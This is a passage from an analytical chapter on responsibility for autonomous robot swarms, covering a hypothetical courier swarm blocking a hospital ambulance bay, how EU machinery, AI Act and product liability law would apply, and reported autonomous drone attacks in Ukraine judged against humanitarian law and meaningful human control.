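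The disagreement is partly about what the officer is responsible for. He clearly did wrong by sending the children, but he did not choose those victims. In the hospital case, people chose to release the swarm, but nobody chose to block the bay. In both cases, how much of the injury can be attributed to the earlier choice depends on how foreseeable the injury was. The chapter accepts that a gap in responsibility may remain when the consequences are unforeseeable. Its claim is therefore only that autonomous machines do not always create such a gap, and that a lack of control is not enough to create one.

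The chapter also argues that a gap need not be a problem, because a programmer who fixes the fault can prevent a repetition, as blame does, and practices such as a funeral can affirm the victim's dignity, as punishment does. Both arguments are weaker than they look. Fixing the waiting rule has to be someone's job, so preventing a repetition still depends on role responsibility even if nobody deserves blame. And the patient's family would not learn from a funeral why the ambulance could not get through.

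*Consent Chain Degradation* cites a different defence by the philosopher John Danaher, who holds that responsibility gaps are sometimes desirable because they spare people tragic choices. That might apply to a machine deciding which of two casualties to treat first. It does not apply to the blocked bay, because nobody there faced a tragic choice and a boundary on a map would have kept the robots out.

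### Changing the facts

In the original case, there is no gap in responsibility if the robots went into service after the warnings appeared and nobody had checked the hospital entrances. The developer and the neighbourhoods share the blame, but the developer bears most of it because it wrote the waiting rule and was best placed to measure its effect. Other versions of the case lead to different results.

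Suppose the developer had seen robots crowd around a shop door during trials. Someone is then responsible for the blocked entrance, and who that is depends on who knew about the danger. Sparrow thinks that makers who openly state a limitation pass responsibility to those who use the machine anyway. That is fair if the developer told the committees plainly that robots may block doors, but much less fair if the warning was a line about "local density effects" deep in a technical appendix. If the developer said nothing, the developer is to blame.

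In another version, the robots originally kept three metres apart, so only four fitted into the bay and a porter could clear it in 40 seconds. One night, the supplier installed an update that cut the distance to one metre to speed up handovers, which made room for 36. The description that had passed control to the owners was no longer accurate. On Matthias's account of the manual, the supplier is therefore clearly responsible, at least until the owners receive a new description and a chance to refuse the change. If the robots had instead learned from experience to shorten the distance, nobody would have approved the change, and the case would be much closer to Matthias's lift. Even then, a gap in responsibility would not be inevitable, because the supplier could have set a minimum distance that learning could not change.

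An outsider could also cause the blockage without any hacking, by ordering 36 small deliveries to the hospital entrance at once as a prank. The prankster is morally responsible, even if the police never find out who it was. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares such cases to stepping in chewing gum, where whoever dropped it is to blame but is long gone. The owners may share the blame if they let anonymous customers order without limit, since Winfield and colleagues recommend identifying senders and capping the number of deliveries. If the outsider was a florist with a half-price offer, who had no reason to think about ambulances, the florist is only causally responsible, and moral responsibility has to be settled as in the original case.

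Responsibility is hardest to assign when the blockage involves two swarms with different owners. Suppose each waiting robot attracts an average of 0.6 others from its own swarm and 0.6 from the other swarm. With either swarm alone, the crowd would stop growing because each robot attracts fewer than one other on average. With both present, each robot attracts 1.2 others, and the crowd grows until the bay is full. Investigators could tell from the robots' markings that 18 belonged to each owner, but not whose robots were at fault, since neither swarm would have filled the bay without the other.

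If the two owners had agreed that their robots would exchange parcels, they should have tested the swarms together. Neither did, so both are at fault, and what remains hard is dividing the blame between them. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The chapter's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, after one man had left its doors open, another had failed to check them and the designers had built an unstable ship. Goetze, in *Mind the Gap*, counts the dilution of agency in large design teams among the sources of the responsibility gap, but the Orlando case is not a gap, because both owners share the blame.

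A real gap in responsibility can arise if the swarms belong to rival companies that launched in the same month without knowing each other's plans. Each company may have tested its own swarm thoroughly, but no test of one swarm would have revealed the danger, and neither company had access to the other's robots. If no city office was responsible for checking how the swarms behave together, nobody failed in a duty. The patient's injury still came from machines that two companies chose to put on the street for profit, so it is not simply bad luck in the way that losing a vehicle in a sandstorm on Mars is. The gap would close after the first such accident, because every company and city would then know that swarms can be dangerous together even if each is safe separately.

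## How European Union product law applies to a swarm

Under European Union law, the company that made the courier robots has safety duties before it sells the first one, and it may have to compensate the patient in the blocked ambulance afterwards. Suppose it starts selling the robots in the EU in March 2027, and the six neighbourhoods buy 500 of them. Three laws matter:

- The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, contains the safety requirements that a machine must meet before anyone sells it or puts it into use.
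- The AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for artificial intelligence that could endanger people. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the Act applies to machines.
- The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), or Product Liability Directive, gives people injured by a defective product a claim against its manufacturer.

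Two of the dates below reflect changes made in 2026. A correction in May moved the liability date forward by one day, and the Omnibus set the date for AI in machinery.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | The new liability rules cover products first marketed from this day |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006 |
| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for requirements on high-risk AI to apply within the machinery rules |

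The Machinery Regulation exempts machines built for research and for temporary use in laboratories. A swarm may therefore first have to comply with the regulation when it leaves the laboratory. Machines designed for military or police use are also exempt.

### One product or five hundred

A single courier robot is clearly machinery. Several machines also count as one piece of machinery if they are "arranged and controlled so that they function as an integral whole" to achieve the same end. Engineers call this an assembly, and a production line is the standard example.

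A warehouse fleet that follows a central planner fits the definition well. The courier swarm is harder to classify. Each robot carries its own parcel and can make a short trip alone, and no computer controls the group, but on longer trips no robot can finish a delivery without the others. The old directive defined assemblies in the same words, and under the usual reading the machines needed a common control system as well as a common function. Five hundred copies of one program may not count as a common control system. But the definition does not require central control, and the company arranged for the robots to work together when it wrote the handover rule.

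The classification has practical consequences:

| | Each robot is the product | The swarm is the product |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | One robot in foreseeable surroundings | Also the interactions between robots |
| Manufacturer's declaration of conformity | Covers the robot | Covers the group |
| Safety-related controls | Must work in each robot | Must work coherently across the group |
| Buying more robots | Adds products | May change the product |

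The company would be wise to assume that it is selling an assembly. If each robot counted as a separate product, a manufacturer could avoid the explicit duty to assess interactions by leaving out the central computer, even though a decentralised group is harder to predict. The company would still have to consider crowds of robots, because each product must be safe under reasonably foreseeable conditions and the waiting rule makes it certain that other robots will be nearby. But only treating the group as an assembly clearly makes the company responsible for the group as a whole.

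If the neighbourhoods bought robots from two makers and linked them, they might become the manufacturer of the combined swarm, because the Machinery Regulation counts anyone who manufactures machinery and puts it into service for their own use as its manufacturer. They would then have to assess the risks and sign the declaration, which few residents' committees could do competently.

The Regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, which is broad enough to include a swarm blocking an ambulance. However, many of the detailed requirements concern machines hitting, crushing or cutting people, so a manufacturer working through them could easily overlook the risk of blocking an ambulance bay.

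The requirement for stop controls shows a similar bias. When machines are designed to work together, the controls must be able to stop all related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. At the hospital, the danger came from robots that had already stopped. However, the Regulation also requires that an emergency stop create no additional risks, and it allows the stop to trigger protective movements. The company could therefore provide a command that makes the robots clear doorways and driveways before they halt.

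### What a supervisor has to see

The courier robots are also "autonomous mobile machinery", because they perform their essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. Depending on the risk assessment, they must either work inside a protected enclosure or be able to detect people, animals and obstacles, or both. The instructions must describe where the robots are meant to travel and work. The robots at the hospital would meet the detection requirement, since each detected the ambulance and stopped.

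Where relevant, such machines must have a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a person at a distance. The information must give a "complete and accurate view" of what the machine is doing. The supervisor may remotely start a machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, but may do nothing else to it through this function, and may take these actions only while able to see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly. The Regulation does not require the supervisor to watch constantly or limit how many machines one person may supervise.

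For one robot, a camera picture and a map might be enough. For 500, a literal reading of the Regulation would require 500 complete views, which nobody could take in. A map of crowding in each place would show the danger at the hospital more accurately, because every robot's own status there was normal. But such a map could hide a single robot with failed motors, so the supervisor needs both the map and the status of individual robots. The same Regulation, however, tells manufacturers to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration.

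If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate. Applied strictly, this rule means that a lost link could stop all 500 robots where they stand, as probably happened to the robotaxis in Wuhan, even though a decentralised swarm can work without a centre. But the Regulation also requires that a lost connection not lead to a hazardous situation. To meet both requirements, each robot would have to drive to a safe parking place by itself before shutting down.

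Much depends on whether "active" means that the function is switched on or that the link works at every moment. The European Commission is preparing a non-binding guide to the Regulation. Its section on autonomous mobile machines was still unfinished in November 2026, about two months before the Regulation applies, according to *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an article by IBF Solutions, which sells machine-safety software.

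### Robots that learn and swarms that grow

The Machinery Regulation has special rules for "self-evolving behaviour", which changes as a machine learns. The manufacturer must assess the hazards it can foresee from the intended learning. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Its software-based safety systems must record data about their decisions, and these data must remain available for a year.

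If machine learning that continues to evolve performs a safety function, such as recognising people, an outside body must assess it before sale. Manufacturers may assess most other machines themselves. It is less clear whether a neural network counts as self-evolving if it was trained before sale and no longer changes. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) show that the outside assessors have a technical sheet on these categories.

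These rules do not fit emergent behaviour, because a swarm can do something new while every robot's program stays the same. The courier robots do not learn. In the simple model of the hospital crowd, each waiting robot attracts 0.8 others when the swarm has 500 members, and that number rises in proportion to the swarm's size. It reaches 1 at 625 robots, and in any larger swarm the crowd grows until the bay is full. If the neighbourhoods buy another 150 robots, the swarm will pass this threshold even if every new robot meets the rules and no existing robot is altered.

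Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for it, apart from private users who modify their own machines. The change can be physical or digital, but it must meet three conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It makes further protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety controls, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong.

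Buying 150 more robots could meet these conditions only if the swarm as a whole counts as the machine. Even then, the remedy might be a new boundary on a map, which may not count as a guard or a protective device. The company could avoid this argument by stating a maximum number of robots in the instructions and testing the swarm up to that number.

The update that cut the distance between robots from three metres to one was not a substantial modification, because the supplier had planned it. If the supplier is also the manufacturer, it remains responsible. If a neighbourhood's contractor had made the same change, the contractor might have become the manufacturer. In April 2026, experts were still drafting the part of the Commission's guide on substantial modification, according to *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, a meeting report by CECE, the construction equipment industry's association.

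### When the AI Act applies

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the current rules. AI in a machine is high-risk if it is either a safety component or the machine itself, and product law also requires an outside body to assess that component or machine. A camera system that keeps learning to recognise people and slows the robot near them would qualify.

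The AI Act almost certainly would not treat the courier robots' waiting rule as AI, because it excludes software that only carries out rules people have written in full. Even a neural network that did the same job might not count as a safety component. Under the Digital Omnibus, AI that serves only efficiency or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. At the hospital, the waiting rule worked as its designers intended, and the danger came from many robots following it at once.

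The Act's human oversight rules require a high-risk system to be designed so that people can understand its limits, notice when something is wrong, disregard its output and stop it in a safe state. The system must also log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace situations in which it may present a risk. In the version with the learning camera, these duties would concern the recognition of people. The logs might show that 36 cameras had correctly recognised the ambulance crew, but not why 36 robots were in the bay.

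Since July 2026, these duties no longer apply to machinery directly. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a few articles apply, including the definition of high-risk AI. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the stated aim is to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, but the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until then, the swarm sold in March 2027 has to meet only the machinery rules.

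The Omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that the new requirements must reflect, including those on oversight, logging, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The list omits the article that requires organisations using high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The company may therefore have to build a swarm that people can oversee, but these laws do not require the neighbourhoods to employ anyone capable of overseeing it. National rules could fill this gap, since the Machinery Regulation lets member states set rules to protect people while machines are in use.

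Replacement robots may have to meet requirements that do not apply to the rest of the swarm. For AI that remains directly under the Act, a model already on the market may stay on sale after the new duties begin, as long as its design does not change significantly. The Omnibus does not specify whether the Commission must give machinery the same concession. If the Commission does not, replacements bought in autumn 2028 will have to meet the new requirements, and an investigator may find different kinds of logs in robots that had worked side by side.

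Member states may also allow companies to test high-risk AI in machines under real conditions before sale, following a plan agreed with the authorities. These tests could provide evidence that laboratories cannot. But they are open only to high-risk AI, so a swarm whose robots follow simple, fixed rules would not qualify, even if the group behaved unpredictably.

### A defect in robots that work as specified

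The Product Liability Directive requires the patient to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a product that meets the company's own specification can still be defective.

Courts must also consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with the product, including products connected to it. This suits a swarm well, because a courier robot that is harmless alone may still be defective if the company designed it to wait where other robots wait and did nothing to keep them out of ambulance bays. If a boundary on the map would have prevented the blockage, it would be a weak argument that nobody can expect a delivery robot to understand hospital traffic.

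The Directive has no equivalent of the assembly. It defines a product as any movable item, even one connected to another, which suggests that each robot is a separate product. But it also counts software as a product, so the patient could argue that the program all 500 robots share is defective, without having to settle whether the swarm is one product or many.

She would not have to identify a faulty robot either. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 ruling by the EU's highest court on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators from a group with an unusually high failure rate. The court held that such a device could count as defective without proof that it was faulty itself. The ruling would help most if a whole series of robots had unreliable motors. It fits the hospital case less closely, because none of the 36 robots had failed and the complaint concerns their shared design.

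### Evidence and presumptions

A patient with no access to the code would have difficulty proving how a crowd formed. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The order must be proportionate and take trade secrets into account, and the court can require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form. A single timeline of the 36 robots would be much more useful than 36 separate log files. She could also ask for simulation results and any measurement of how strongly waiting robots attract others.

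The Directive then allows courts to presume a defect in several situations, although the company may rebut the presumption:

| Reason for presuming a defect | Looking at one robot | Looking at the group |
|---|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | Applies | Applies |
| The product breaks a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The robot may meet every rule | A hazard from interactions that the company ignored may break one |
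| An obvious malfunction caused the harm | No robot malfunctioned | Thirty-six robots filling an ambulance bay could count |
| Proof is excessively difficult and a defect is likely | Hard to show from one robot's data | A simulation of the swarm might show it |

The classification under the Machinery Regulation therefore also affects the compensation claim. If the swarm is an assembly, the patient can point to a specific duty to deal with risks from interactions, but if each robot is a separate machine, she has to argue from the general duty to make each one safe under foreseeable conditions.

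Proving causation is a separate difficulty. Courts presume causation when a product is defective and the harm is of a kind that typically results from such a defect. A broken ankle is a typical result of a robot failing to stop, but lasting harm from a late arrival in the emergency department is less obviously a typical result of a defective waiting rule. The patient would probably need medical evidence that the six-minute delay caused her harm. If technical or scientific complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume the causal link once she has shown that it is likely.

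The law may also allow a company to delete data before an injured patient sues. She normally has three years to sue, starting when she knows, or should know, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. The Machinery Regulation requires data on the decisions of a learning machine's safety system to be kept for only one year, and solely so that the manufacturer can prove conformity to the authorities. If she sues after 18 months, the company may have lawfully deleted the data, and the presumption for withholding evidence may not help her because the company no longer has any data to disclose. The Regulation does not require such records of decisions for robots that do not learn, and it does not expressly require a synchronised record of the messages that robots exchange.

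The neighbourhoods may also hold some of the logs. Owning the robots does not make the neighbourhoods manufacturers, so the Directive's disclosure rules may not apply to them. The patient could still sue them under national law, but would usually have to prove that they were at fault. The Commission proposed a directive to make such claims easier in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Several makers and defects nobody could discover

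If two makers had each supplied 18 of the 36 robots, the result would depend on what the makers could expect. Makers who had agreed that their robots would exchange parcels would have known that the two swarms would mix, so a court could consider the combined effect when judging either product. If it found both defective, the patient could claim the full amount from either maker, which could then seek a share from the other under national law. A software firm that had supplied a defective waiting rule could also be liable. None of these companies could reduce what it owed the patient by blaming a third party, such as someone who ordered 36 deliveries at once as a prank.

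Rival companies that launched without knowing each other's plans have a stronger defence. Each could argue that nobody expected people to use its robots with the other company's, and that its own swarm was safe. If a court agreed with both companies, neither product would be defective, and the rule on shared liability would not help the patient, because it divides liability only among companies that are already liable.

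A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence should fail for the blocked hospital entrance, because the warnings were published before the sale, whether or not the company had read them. A pilot with 100 robots that revealed nothing does not help the company either, if a simulation of all 500 would have shown the crowd.

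The defence is stronger for a pattern that no available simulation or trial could have revealed. But under the Product Liability Directive, knowledge gained after the sale also counts while the product remains under the manufacturer's control, which includes being able to send it software updates. If robots blocked a hospital in another city in 2028, the company could no longer rely on what engineers knew in 2027.

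A related rule matters for swarms that grow. A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that arose after sale, unless the defect comes from the lack of a safety update that the manufacturer could have supplied. A company that can see from its update server that the swarm has passed 625 robots would therefore have good reason to change the waiting rule.

### Whether swarms need rules of their own

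There is a good case for keeping the existing laws and applying them properly. Researchers do not agree on what a swarm is, so a special swarm law would lead to disputes about what it covers, and a company might escape it by adding a leader robot. The existing laws already cover much of the hospital case. The company must make its robots safe around other machines they can be expected to work with, and the patient does not have to identify one broken robot.

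The Machinery Regulation also lets the Commission add to the rules without a new law. The Commission can extend the list of machines that require outside assessment if a category presents a serious inherent risk, and uncertainty about how to assess a new technology is one of the grounds for doing so. It can also ask the European standards bodies for a technical standard on groups of autonomous machines. The assurance process *AERoS*, which covers emergent behaviour, would be a useful starting point for that standard.

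There is little sign so far that anyone is using these powers for swarms. CECE reports that the Commission intends to carry over the vast majority of the old machinery standards. A manufacturer that follows an official EU standard can presume that it meets only the legal requirements the standard covers, so a standard for single robots would give no such assurance about interactions between robots. According to IBF Solutions, the working groups for the Commission's guide cover autonomous machines, AI safety functions and cybersecurity, but none is devoted to groups of machines.

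In 2019, an expert group appointed by the Commission proposed a more far-reaching liability rule. If several firms cooperate to supply parts of one "commercial and technological unit", and the victim can show that some part caused the harm but not which one, all the firms should be liable. This would help a patient who cannot tell which of two cooperating makers' robots caused the blockage, but not a victim of the rival companies, because they never cooperated.

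Better product standards would not fully solve that last case either. Product law regulates what companies sell, and nobody sells the combination of two rival swarms. A city could deal with it by requiring permits to use its pavements and issuing them only after companies have tested their swarms together.

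## The autonomous drone attack in Ukraine and the weapons talks in Geneva

European machinery law exempts robots designed for military use. The most important rules for a swarm that carries explosives come from the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, which limits whom and what the parties to a war may attack. Governments have discussed for more than ten years whether that law is enough for weapons that select their own targets. Since June 2026 they have had a reported attack to consider, and since November they have had a two-year programme for drafting rules.

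### Ten drones in a set area

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, says that in 2024 ten quadcopters flew to the front line near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, and operated there without a link to any operator. By his account, their software searched a set area, selected targets and attacked them without anyone's approval. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said of the drones' autonomous mode, as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. New Scientist published his account in June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which summarises it, the test was a one-off and killed two Russian soldiers.

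The story relies on Kokhanovskyy's account, and as a manufacturer he has an interest in what people think Ukrainian drones can do. Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test and officially maintains that it fields no weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). The OECD's incident database entry, *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), describes these as the first confirmed deaths of their kind, but that wording comes from an AI-generated summary. The drones sent back no video, so someone must have established the deaths another way, for example by flying a reconnaissance drone over the area later.

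The attack in Ukraine may not have been the first by an autonomous drone. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2021 United Nations report on the war in Libya, where Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones engaged retreating forces without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that those drones were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this.

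Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, and Small Wars Journal both call the ten Ukrainian drones a swarm, but neither gives evidence that the drones coordinated. Kokhanovskyy's statement that there was no connection refers to the link to the operators, so the drones could still have exchanged messages with each other. Each could equally have searched on its own, which would make them what Verbruggen calls a proto-swarm, many machines that attack at once without coordinating. On the present evidence, the drones were a group of autonomous weapons and not a robot swarm.

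The difference affects how much a commander can know before launch. If each drone acts alone, someone who understands one drone can predict most of what ten will do. If the drones coordinate, one drone's mistaken report can lead another to strike the wrong target, and the number of strikes on one spot depends on how the group divides its work.

### The Swarmer software

Ukrainian units regularly use drones that coordinate with each other. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes software from Swarmer, a US-based startup. One officer said his unit had used it more than 100 times. A typical group has only three drones, one for reconnaissance and two that drop bombs. The operator sets the zone to search, orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video, and can abort the mission. The drones then coordinate to determine which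 bomber strikes and when.

This partly supports Fink and Westlake's claim that Ukraine already uses drone swarm systems. The drones adapt to one another's movements and divide the work in a way that resembles what Verbruggen calls coordination by consensus. But three drones make a very small swarm, and an operator directs it from outside.

| Decision | 2024 test, as reported | Swarmer |
|---|---|---|
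| Whether to launch | A person | A person |
| Where to search | A person | A person |
| Which target to attack | The drones | A person |
| Which drone attacks, and when | Unknown; perhaps each drone for itself | The drones together |
| Whether to call off the attack | Nobody, once the link was off | A person |

The Swarmer drones coordinate more than the ten drones in the 2024 test, but people keep more control over killing when they use them. A law aimed at swarms as such would cover the Swarmer drones and might miss the ten from 2024, even though the 2024 test raises the harder legal problems.

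However, Swarmer's operator can transmit to the drones only once a minute, to avoid interference, and so does not have continuous control. If a civilian walks up to the target just after a transmission, the operator may have to wait almost a minute to order the drones to stop.

### What the law requires of an attack

The duty of distinction protects civilians by requiring attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Related rules protect soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. Drones that attack everyone in an area therefore comply only if everyone there is a lawful target throughout the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes this body of law, doubts that this is realistic. It argues in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that autonomous weapons aimed at people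 would carry a significant risk of violations in almost any real battle. One such violation is the denial of quarter, which means conducting an attack on the basis that nobody may survive. The attack Kokhanovskyy describes comes close to that, although using a drone that cannot recognise a surrender is not the same as giving an order to ignore one.

A commander who knows only how accurate one drone is knows too little about a group. Suppose each of ten drones makes one attack and has a 2 per cent chance of mistaking a protected person for a soldier. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. If all ten drones run the same software and always err together, the chance is only 2 per cent, but when an error occurs, all ten attacks are wrongful. The average number of wrongful attacks is 0.2 in both cases. The commander needs to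 know how the errors are related, which tests of a single drone cannot show.

Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can count the people in a picture, but the advantage depends on the commander's plans, so a person has to make the comparison. With weapons like those in the 2024 test, that person has to make it before launch, for every target the drones might find.

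The assessment also has to cover the drones' combined effect. A commander might accept an attack on a military lorry beside a house because one small charge would leave the house standing. If four drones select the same lorry, the house may collapse, even though each drone acted within the commander's assessment. A true swarm may be safer in this respect than drones operating independently, because it could coordinate so that only one drone attacks the lorry.

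The duty to take precautions requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are lawful, to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected. In the 2024 test, as Kokhanovskyy describes it, the crew could verify the area only before the drones went into autonomous mode and could not cancel the attack afterwards. Swarmer's operator can see the target and call off the attack, but only within the limits of one transmission a minute.

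Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also obliges its parties to determine, before they use a new weapon, whether its use would break international law. The United States has not joined that treaty but runs an equivalent review. Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* argues that highly networked and learning weapons need far more testing than the fixed designs reviewers are used to. For a swarm, reviewers would have to test both a single drone and the whole group, at the size the army plans to use, because observing one e-puck robot on a bench did not reveal how its flock would behave.

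### Who can be guilty, and who has to pay

Breaking these rules is not automatically a war crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, meaning that the accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. A commander who knows that families are sheltering in an area and sends drones that attack everyone there could meet this test, but one who carelessly believes that the area is empty usually would not. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for unlawful attacks on civilians, so the outcome may depend on which court hears the case.

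Under the separate doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander can be guilty of crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine applies to a commander who lets drone crews hunt civilians, but it is hard to apply to a mistake by the drones themselves, because a machine cannot commit a crime and so there is no crime that the commander failed to prevent. Small Wars Journal is using a broader idea of responsibility when it writes that commanders remain responsible for the systems they employ. It means that commanders answer for their own decision to use those systems.

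A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces and owes reparation if that conduct broke the law, even if no individual is found guilty. This helps victims of an attack by a group of drones, because they do not have to prove which drone erred or what any individual was thinking. They still have to show that the state broke the law, and a mistake made after every feasible precaution may not be a breach. They also need a court or commission with the power to hear the claim, which many victims of war never get.

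### The commander's decision and the attack nobody sees

Some lawyers conclude that existing law already settles who is responsible. As Castellanos-Jankiewicz summarises their view, the people who deploy a weapon remain liable for the damage it causes, including for how well they took precautions. The commander is responsible because he or she chose to launch the drones, even though they selected the individual victims, just as Sparrow's artillery officer is responsible for stray shells. The argument is especially strong for the 2024 test as Kokhanovskyy describes it, because sending drones that kill everyone in an area amounts to deciding to attack everyone in it.

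Castellanos-Jankiewicz replies that this fails when nobody can observe the attack. If drones fly behind enemy lines while jamming blocks their links, nobody can verify what they detected or attacked, even afterwards. The only evidence left is the instructions given before launch, which may name a kind of target but no particular one. Since international criminal law ties intent to a specific attack, he expects courts would rarely try a commander whose drones unforeseeably killed someone while out of contact.

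His example is a single Russian drone that killed three civilians in the Zaporizhzhia region in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It flew without a communications link, failed to clear a building and exploded near people taking shelter. He asks who intended those deaths, when the operators had selected only a category of target.

The example supports him less than he suggests. Investigators learned a good deal from the wreckage, including that the drone had steered itself. If the petrol station served only civilians, the operators chose an unlawful target, and the drone's autonomy doesn't hide that choice. If the station supplied fuel to the Russian army's opponents, the legal issue is whether the operators expected civilians nearby, which again concerns what they knew before the launch.

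The duty to verify targets depends on what "feasible" covers. If it means only what is possible once the jamming has begun, the duty requires almost nothing. If it also covers the choice of weapon, a commander who could have waited, or sent a drone with a working link, may have broken the law by launching without being able to verify the target. The wider reading is more convincing, since the same duty requires attackers to choose their weapons with civilians in mind. Under that reading, the launch would be unlawful and the state would be responsible, but this would not prove that the commander meant to kill civilians. Existing law is therefore better at establishing a breach than at convicting a person, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz has a good case on the second point.

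Coordination between drones would make attacks harder to investigate. Investigators who recover one drone might find that it attacked because another had reported a target. If the other drone blew itself up, the record of why it reported that target would be lost. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable duties for states that field unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them, which he says the experts' latest draft leaves out. Such duties would not require anyone to reconstruct an individual's intent.

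### What meaningful human control could mean for a swarm

The ICRC and many campaigners want a treaty to guarantee meaningful human control. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven divide the idea into two conditions. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts around it. If soldiers surrender and the reason for attacking them disappears, the attack must stop. Under the "tracing" condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for it. Having someone press a button without information satisfies neither condition.

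Some weapons with a great deal of autonomy come close to meeting both. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by a Dutch peace organisation, describes systems that shoot down incoming munitions. The user is on the spot, can see the surroundings change and can switch the system off, and the targets are simple to define. PAX lists groups of cooperating weapons among the developments that make such control harder. A swarm may search far from its user, for targets that are harder to recognise, and no single drone contains the group's behaviour. People could still control it at several points:

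| What a person controls | What this secures | What can still go wrong in a decentralised group |
|---|---|---|
| The launch | One identifiable person made the decision | Nothing responds to later changes |
| The area and time | The group stays where someone has checked | People move into the area, or a map error shifts the boundary for every drone |
| The type of target | The group attacks only things that look like, say, tanks | One drone's misidentification spreads to the others |
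| Each strike | A person judges every target | Approvals become a bottleneck or a formality |

Control of the launch satisfies tracing if the commander understands how the swarm behaves, which requires testing the whole swarm. It does little for tracking, because the commander cannot change how the swarm responds if someone surrenders ten minutes after launch.

Control of the area helps most when the area is small and the attack is short. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour crosses a square one kilometre wide in 72 seconds, so a check made an hour earlier is weak evidence of who is there now. The boundary must also be correct for every drone, and in Orlando one wrong setting moved it for the whole fleet.

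The ICRC wants states to combine such limits with control of the target type. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. These remain military, while a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon. This restriction is the most useful for a swarm without a link because it relies least on someone noticing a change. It would have ruled out the 2024 test. It does not protect civilians standing next to a tank, and it works only if the drones can tell a tank from a tractor. Drones that share their findings should therefore not all rely on one drone's identification without a check.

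Human control of each strike gives the strongest protection, and Swarmer provides a version of it. It is difficult to maintain with large groups because one person can supervise only a limited number of robots. If an operator could send one approval a minute, sending one to each of 60 drones would take an hour. An operator who approved all 60 at once would hardly have judged each target. Controlling each strike also requires a working link, which an enemy will try to cut.

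Tighter control also takes away some of what the armed forces want from swarms. In *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, Hälterlein (2025) describes how American military thinkers value swarms for adapting in ways that nobody has planned, but also see this as a danger. Planners respond with looser, less direct command, trying to avoid both too much control and too little. He concludes that lawyers will have to rethink how they regulate swarms. But if a swarm is useful only when nobody can anticipate whom it will attack, that is a reason not to arm it, because a commander who cannot anticipate an attack's effects cannot judge whether it is proportionate.

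Controlling only the launch of a decentralised group of drones is therefore not enough, and the safest rule is for a person to approve each strike wherever people might be hit. A weaker set of limits may be defensible against targets such as warships far from any civilian traffic. These limits would confine the drones to a small area, a short time and targets that are military by nature, and would require them to shut themselves down when the time ends.

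### The decision of 21 November 2026

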